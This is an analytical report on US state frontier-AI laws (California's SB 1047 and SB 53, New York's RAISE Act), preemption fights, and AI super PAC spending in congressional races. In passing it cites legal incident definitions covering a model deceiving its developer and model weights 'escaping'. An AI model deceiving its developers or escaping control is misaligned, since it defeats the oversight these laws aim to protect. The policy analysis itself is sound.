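When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had argued publicly against the bill. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group did not endorse any bill but recommended that companies disclose how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents and let employees raise concerns safely.

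Wiener already had a bill to which he could add these recommendations. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records that the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May. At that point the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added safety rules in the Assembly after the report came out. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's fund as the third sponsor.

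Wiener narrowed the bill further to meet opposition, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. He also raised the annual revenue above which developers face the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The final votes were 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

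The law mostly requires companies to describe what they do, and it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

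Much of this was already normal practice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that major developers had voluntarily begun writing and publishing such frameworks. Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener had described SB 1047 in similar terms, although that bill went well beyond anything companies had promised. A legislator has good reason to present a bill as modest when the industry is hostile to it.

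Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment, but now the attorney general can sue. Companies must also report critical incidents within 15 days, including cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law also bars them from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

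### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, six months after the veto of SB 1047. Both are Democrats, but the Senate version's authors ranged from Jabari Brisport, a socialist, to George Borrello, a conservative Republican. The legislature passed the bill in June.

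Bores and Gounardes had already narrowed their bill by then. In the version they introduced, a developer could be responsible for another person's attack if its actions had made the attack substantially easier or more likely, according to the New York State Senate's text. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required the developer's actions to be a substantial factor in a foreseeable attack that the developer could reasonably have prevented. But the bill kept the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million.

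Governor Kathy Hochul had most of the bargaining power after that. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, SB 53 (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists for technology companies had argued that the states should have the same rules. Hochul's opening offer was almost a copy of SB 53, and legislative leaders then secured some stronger provisions, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

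| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
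| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for a repeat violation | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the final rewrite removed audits and whistleblower protections, but the text legislators passed in June contained neither.

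New York's version is stricter than California's in a few ways. It gives developers less time to report incidents and sets a higher penalty for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay for its work. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) lets this office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. That power could matter more than the other differences, because the office could strengthen the law without another vote in the legislature.

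### What these authors changed

Most similar bills in other states came after Wiener published an outline of his proposal in September 2023. The RAISE Act followed in 2025, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that a handful of other states introduced frontier-model bills in 2026. Illinois legislators passed one that requires yearly outside audits, a requirement Wiener had twice failed to make law. This order is consistent with the idea that Wiener's bills spread, but it does not rule out that the same advocacy groups would have brought a similar draft to another legislator. Legislators could easily have come across the idea, since hundreds of AI experts and executives had signed a statement in 2023 saying that the technology might cause human extinction. Still, few other California legislators seem likely to have carried such a bill in 2024,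 when much of the state's tech industry opposed it.

No accident or scandal explains the timing of either California bill. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had made AI a popular subject in every legislature, but that does not explain this particular remedy. SB 53's safety rules followed the experts' report by weeks, and the group that wrote the report existed because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Wiener's failed bill therefore helped create the opening for SB 53. In Kingdon's terms, SB 1047 softened up the legislature, and it also led the governor to commission the evidence he later relied on. Newsom might eventually have asked experts for advice anyway, but without a bill to veto, he probably would not have promised to act on it.

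The bills' texts are the best evidence of influence, and they show less influence by Wiener in California than outside it. The threshold of 10^26 operations had appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. The main provisions of SB 53 came from the experts' report and existing company practices. In New York, however, the RAISE Act's definition of a safety incident closely followed SB 1047's. Both definitions covered the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both bills also gave companies 72 hours to report such incidents. Hochul's rewrite kept that deadline, so New York's law now includes a rule from California's vetoed bill that California's own law lacks. Both bills may have drawn on the same outside draft, in which case whoever wrote it deserves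 some of the credit.

Hochul's rewrite closely copied California's law, including its use of "wildfire forecasting and prevention" as an example of what AI can do for the state's residents. Bores and Gounardes therefore shaped only a few provisions of New York's law. But without their bill, Hochul would have had nothing to rewrite, and New York might have no such law.

### Colorado and Connecticut

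Other legislators started from harms that had already occurred. Colorado's 2024 law, by the Democratic state senator Robert Rodriguez, covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that made or used these systems had to take reasonable care to keep them from discriminating. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed the start date from February to June 2026, then narrowed the law considerably in 2026. Brennen writes that broad protection against discrimination by algorithms has nearly collapsed across the states this year.

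In Connecticut, the Democratic state senator James Maroney carried a very similar bill in 2024. The state senate passed it, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the house never voted on it. Much the same happened in 2025. The state enacted AI legislation in 2026 that included whistleblower protections for people who work for frontier developers. According to Brennen, the legislation did not require those developers to assess risks, report incidents or submit to audits.

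Maroney had also brought together legislators from many states, including Rodriguez, to compare drafts. He may therefore have had more effect on Colorado's 2024 law than on anything in Connecticut that year, though a legislative effectiveness score would not include that effect. Colorado's later retreat from the law reduced the value of his influence.

Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all four states, and in each the governor was a major obstacle to the author's original bill. Differences in party control therefore cannot explain the outcomes. Governors of states that compete for technology companies have reason to fear driving them away, and a governor's signature is much harder to replace than a bill's author. Wiener got his law by accepting a version that the governor's own experts had made easy to sign.

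### Keeping AI out of party politics

Before ChatGPT, legislators from both parties had often supported AI laws. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff tried to explain why in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), using a survey and four case studies. In December 2021, following up an earlier email experiment, they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Of these, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But Democrats preferred formal regulation more often (67%) than Republicans did (38%).

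Fewer than 2% of offices answered, and those that did were probably more interested in AI than most. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could have missed even a 15-point gap between the parties. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is therefore more informative than the apparent agreement on other questions.

The case studies compared laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, Republican representative Greg Chaney sponsored a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free from bias, and opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. Chaney and his allies then argued for transparency instead, and the legislature unanimously passed a bill that opened the software to public inspection. The head of a bail industry trade association had helped draft it.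 Bail companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want the software regulated.

Both parties in Illinois supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some Republicans there supported limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, although these included a pause on new purchases.

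Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for the tactic behind the more bipartisan results. An advocate places a new issue in whichever policy field offers the best political prospects, often the one that divides the parties least. Unlike in venue shopping, the issue can stay with the same institution. Facial recognition could have been only a policing issue, on which the parties had fixed positions, but its supporters also made it an education issue.

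The comparison in Colorado cannot show that this choice won the Republican votes, because the testimony also changed. In 2021, ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for major exemptions, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it. A divided or absent industry might have produced the same result in any policy field. The researchers also studied only enacted laws, as they acknowledge, so they could not see how often the tactic fails.

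SB 53 fits their broader finding that disclosure attracts wider support than stronger rules. Such agreement may not last, because one side can see disclosure as a step toward stronger rules while the other sees it as a way to prevent them.

States have passed many more AI laws since then. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022. The White House counted more than 1,000 introduced in 2025 alone, and Brennen counted 159 AI laws passed that year. States had enacted another 109 by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Most bills do not pass. For example, only 14 of the more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026 had become law by July.

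Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had authors from both parties, as did 31% of those enacted in the first half of 2026. For lead authors alone, the shares were 11% and 7%. The parties increasingly work separately on the same subjects. In 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, though only Democratic states have passed frontier-model laws.

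### The case against state laws

Companies' most common objection is that they cannot follow a different set of rules in every state. This is a serious problem for a small company whose chatbot must meet 14 new laws with different rules on age checks. The objection is weaker against frontier-model laws, which mainly cover a few very large companies and are now nearly identical in California and New York. The need for uniform rules also doesn't justify choosing the weaker standard, since the two states could have had the same rules if California had adopted New York's.

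SB 1047 also worried people who develop open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot switch off a stranger's copy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill put no "immutable kill switch" in downloaded models, and the final text limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. But a developer still had to consider, before release, whether someone could make the model dangerous by modifying it. Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap, so this might have stopped a company from releasing its most capable models openly. Supporters could fairly answer that a model anyone can turn into a weapon should not be public, but they would still be accepting that the bill could restrict open releases. SB 53 removed most of the problem by dropping the ban on risky releases.

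The third objection is that legislators should not regulate disasters that have never happened. Newsom rejected this argument even as he vetoed SB 1047, although he wanted rules based on stronger evidence. The legislature's analysts also recognised the difficulty: rules based on thin evidence may be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to act. A disclosure law is a reasonable response, because it costs large companies little and produces some of the missing evidence. The argument for waiting has also weakened. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, which opposes state rules on frontier models, has itself restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds.

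### Attempts to override the states

Opponents who lose in state legislatures can ask the federal government to override the result. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a freeze on state AI laws to a budget bill, which was exempt from the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The House approved a ten-year freeze, and the Senate's version made federal money conditional on compliance. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze. The opposition was weaker than this margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the freeze's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. But the vote showed that too few Republicans would support a freeze with no federal rules in return.

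President Trump then acted without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order created a task force to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

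An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but the threat may have discouraged some legislatures. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025. Brennen found no clear partisan pattern in which states held back, and no sign that states with more broadband money at stake were more cautious. The order also listed subjects that federal policy should leave to the states, including child safety and data centres. States passed many laws on both in 2026, but the order may have had little to do with it because both subjects were already popular.

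In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress had not done so by July. Preemption may become harder to pass in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress after winning the November 2026 midterms, because they may want federal safety rules in exchange. Companies could get part of what they want without preemption, because California and New York both let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if state officials find it at least as strict.

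## Elections, money and briefings around AI lawmakers

The lead sponsors of the California and New York laws both ran for Congress in 2026. Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, after AI investors spent millions of dollars against him. Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco in November. Other legislators will probably judge from these two campaigns how sponsoring an AI safety law affects a career.

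### The money in Bores's primary

Leading the Future is a super PAC that wants Congress, not the states, to write the rules for AI. By 31 March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. Four people gave almost all of it. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Citation Needed reports that the organisers modelled the super PAC on the crypto industry's Fairshake and that the two groups share a strategist. Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, Think Big, ran the campaign against Bores. An early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026).

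Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs a rival network called Public First. Its Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, got nearly all its money from other Public First groups. One of them, Public First Action, need not name its donors, though Anthropic is known to have given it $20 million. Carson said the network had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Citation Needed nevertheless calls Anthropic the network's chief funder, and outsiders cannot check which account is right without a list of donors.

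Think Big had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by February, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the first $450,000 from Public First's side. By early June, Bores's supporters had outspent his opponents, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. The same page lists $57,500 in donations to Bores from OpenAI employees, although OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks.

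| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | Transformer |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Brown and colleagues |

Final spending against Bores was $8.16 million in federal filings available on 1 December, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* reports that the group of that name spent $15.03 million supporting him. Including smaller groups, Rogelberg (2026) counts about $19 million spent for Bores in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The total may be too high, because Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows a digital advertising purchase of exactly $294,142 six times in three days, and some of these entries could be repeat reports of the same purchase.

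### Why the result does not show what the money did

Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, won with 39% of the vote. Bores's supporters had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher. Spending against Bores or for Lasher therefore came to about $18 million, nearly as much as the spending for Bores.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). City & State (2026) found that 68% of the money Lasher had raised came from Manhattan, compared with 16% for Bores. Rogelberg writes that observers expected Lasher to win.

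Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. His account is plausible, but Encode sponsors AI safety bills and has an interest in believing it. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as voters start paying attention, and Bores had millions of dollars of favourable advertising.

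Suppose Bores won 35% of the vote but would have won 30% without any outside money. The attacks might have lowered his share by 6 points, while the publicity they brought him raised it by 4 and his supporters' advertisements raised it by 7. Or the attacks might have lowered it by 1 point and brought no useful publicity, while the advertisements raised it by 6. A researcher could not tell from the result alone how much damage the attacks did, and would need to compare many similar candidates, some of whom had escaped attack for reasons unrelated to their chances.

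The race is even weaker evidence of whether voters want AI regulated. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Carson had told Brown and colleagues before the vote that "we win either way." Lasher and Bores would probably vote the same way on most AI bills in the House. If Bores's defeat changes federal law, it will more likely be because nobody else writes the bills he would have written.

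### Wiener's win and what he wants

Wiener and his opponent in San Francisco, Connie Chan, a member of the city's board of supervisors, also agreed that AI must be regulated, according to KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026). They disagreed about how, and in their debate each claimed to be the tougher regulator (Miller, *Two progressives, one congressional seat*, 2026). Pelosi endorsed Chan. Because both candidates supported regulation, Wiener's narrow win does not show that he won because of his record on AI.

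Public First Action backed Wiener with more than $3 million, and his opponents criticised him for benefiting from a group that Anthropic helps to fund. In an MIT Technology Review interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), Wiener replied that the group backed him because he was the first American legislator to get a law regulating AI passed. That is true only of laws on the most advanced models, since Illinois regulated AI in job interviews in 2019 and Colorado passed its law on AI discrimination in 2024.

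The timing is a better defence, because Carson's super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. The super PAC's support therefore cannot explain why Wiener wrote SB 1047 in 2024, but it could affect what he does next. A lawmaker who expects a company's allies to pay for future campaigns has a reason to avoid rules that would hurt that company specifically, even if nobody asks for a favour.

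The aims Wiener has stated so far would restrict Anthropic along with its competitors. In the interview, he called for a strong federal regulator, whistleblower protections, testing and audits, and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The audit and shutdown requirements were in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. He also opposes broad preemption of state AI laws and wants a seat on a select committee on AI if House Democrats create one.

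By December, Wiener's proposals had gone further. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reports that Wiener wants Congress to act within its first 100 days. He called for blocking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, until strong safeguards exist, and for limiting the computing power that companies use for research and training. Neither measure was in the law he passed in California.

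### What a first-term member can do

Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that Wiener's record as a bill author does not guarantee him power over AI in Congress. A new member of the House can introduce any bill on the first day, recruit cosponsors, and question witnesses and propose amendments in committee. But party leaders largely decide which committees new members join, and chairs decide which bills get a hearing. In California, Wiener was one of 40 senators and chaired the budget committee while carrying SB 53. In the House he will be one of 435 members and will not chair anything important at first.

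House members can force a vote on a bill held up in committee if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. The bill would then need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will control both chambers but will be far short of those numbers. A cap on computing power therefore has little chance of becoming law soon without substantial Republican support, whoever sponsors it.

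Wiener has the advantage of belonging to the majority. He also knows a subject that many colleagues now need to learn, and Krehbiel's theory predicts that the House will give such a member some latitude. His best chance of changing federal law may be to get provisions into someone else's bill, which Eatough and Preece found is often how House members' text becomes law. For example, he could supply tested language on incident reports or whistleblowers to a committee chair writing a large technology bill.

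A select committee would probably help Wiener get issues considered more than it would help him pass laws. The House creates these committees to address particular subjects and usually lets them hold hearings and publish recommendations, while the permanent committees keep the power to send bills to the floor. Representative Ro Khanna has already proposed legislation for a federal AI regulator, so Congress doesn't need Wiener to introduce that idea. The block on recursive self-improvement is more distinctive, so its progress would be a better sign of his influence.

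Wiener's move also means the California legislature loses a member who was willing to fight large companies and had two years left before his term limit. He passed a state net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from slowing some websites, against fierce opposition from telecom and cable companies (Mission Local, 2026). The outside sponsors of his AI bills are still there, and other legislators have since carried bills for them. But the bills that were easiest to place with a new author, such as Marc Berman's on synthetic DNA, had little organised opposition.

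### Whether the attacks deter other authors

Before the primary, Bores warned that the spending against him would discourage other legislators from regulating AI, and he wrote in an essay for *The Nation* that a victory would show them that "the spending can be withstood". He was raising money at the time, so he had reason to make the stakes sound high. But his opponents also seem to have wanted to influence other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warns them not to lead a push for regulation without the industry, and Public First promises to help them if they do.

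Even a small electoral threat can deter legislators. The California Republican in Chen and Kappelman's study went months without posting about guns after party leaders reportedly warned of consequences at the next election. An attack like the one on Bores costs about $8 million, and the Leading the Future network had $140 million by August, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). That would pay for about 17 such campaigns. The country has more than 7,000 state legislators, but most never run for Congress, so the threat falls mainly on ambitious members, who are also the most likely to take on a difficult new subject. AI super PACs have also begun spending in state races, which extends the risk to members who only want to keep their seats.

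Some legislators have kept working on AI bills despite the pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah house, refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his state senate campaign, won in June, and told Axios he would keep working on the same issues. In Illinois, one of the states where the AI super PACs have concentrated their spending, legislators passed their own frontier-model bill this year.

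The attacks did not silence everyone, as these cases show, but there is no record of how many legislators quietly decided not to introduce a bill. Fewer states had enacted AI laws by July 2026 than by the same point in 2025. The attacks may have deterred legislators, but the drop could also reflect Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which came in December 2025, only a couple of months before the first large sums in Bores's race. Legislatures that had passed popular AI bills in 2025 may also have had less left to do.

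There is more visible evidence for the rival reading, that attacks make an author and the issue better known. Bores went from state assemblyman to national figure, and the attacks also brought him allies. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million for him and told Brown and colleagues that he did so as a direct result of OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates. An author whom Leading the Future attacks can now hope for a large sum in support, which weakens the threat. But Public First may not spend $15 million on the next author, particularly one in a less prominent district.

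It is less clear whether voters noticed. Rogelberg cites a survey in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Interest grew later in the year for reasons unrelated to Bores. Pho (2026) reports in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that San Francisco voters began asking canvassers different questions about AI after an Anthropic researcher caused alarm in September about companies "gambling with our lives".

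On this evidence, the attack on Bores probably publicised him more than it frightened legislators already committed to AI bills. It may have deterred legislators who were still deciding whether to start. Advocates could test this by recording every legislator they ask to carry a bill, and why any refuse, before and after the next large attack.

### Briefings, sponsors and staff

Advocates can also try to influence legislators between elections. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed members of both houses of Parliament one at a time on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It reported more than 70 of these briefings by May 2025. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians, about one in fifteen members of the two houses, had publicly supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

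The small group behind the campaign recruited many supporters on a subject that most politicians had barely considered. But signing a statement takes much less effort than carrying a bill, and the number of supporters does not show how many changed their minds. The governing Labour party had already promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the government had still not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes had introduced a private member's bill to create an AI regulator in 2023, before the briefings began. The campaign may have made it harder for ministers to drop their promise, but the counts of meetings and supporters do not show that it produced legislation.

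The American field experiments suggest that this kind of work has mixed prospects. Zelizer's briefings won some extra cosponsors, while lobbyists who supplied similar information had no detectable effect. Those legislators were responding to existing bills. A briefing campaign for a new law also needs a draft and a member willing to introduce it.

Outside sponsors supply the draft of a bill, and their work has left the clearest evidence of results. Official analyses or the legislators' offices name the groups behind SB 1047, SB 53 and the 2026 law on synthetic DNA. All but SB 1047 became law. Encode had a part in all three, so its influence does not depend on one legislator. The record does not show whether Wiener would have written something similar without the groups, or how much of each text they wrote. Few legislatures disclose sponsors as California does, so comparable work in other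 states is harder to trace.

A third route is to place people with technical knowledge in legislators' offices. In Washington, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress run fellowships that do this, and they, not Congress, usually pay the fellows. A fellow can draft a bill, suggest witnesses for a hearing, or notice that a clause on AI would fit into a larger bill that is about to pass. Unlike a lobbyist, the fellow answers to the member and works on whatever the office needs. Critics object that donors with strong views about AI can use the programmes to influence the offices that write the rules.

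People outside the office usually don't know which bills a fellow worked on, because bills don't carry staff names. Programmes can list their successes, but an office that accepts an AI specialist was probably already interested in AI and might have introduced the same bill with another aide. Slaughter's office shows what a dedicated aide can contribute over several years, though her genetic discrimination bill was already eight years old when that aide arrived. The closest experimental evidence comes from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which increased the number of bills citing research but did not aim to increase the number of bills overall.

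If more offices wanted fellows than the fellowship programmes could supply, the programmes could run a fairer test by drawing lots among equally suitable offices. They could then compare how many AI bills and amendments each group introduced over the next two years. Offices that lost the draw could still hire someone with similar knowledge, so the comparison would measure what the placement added.
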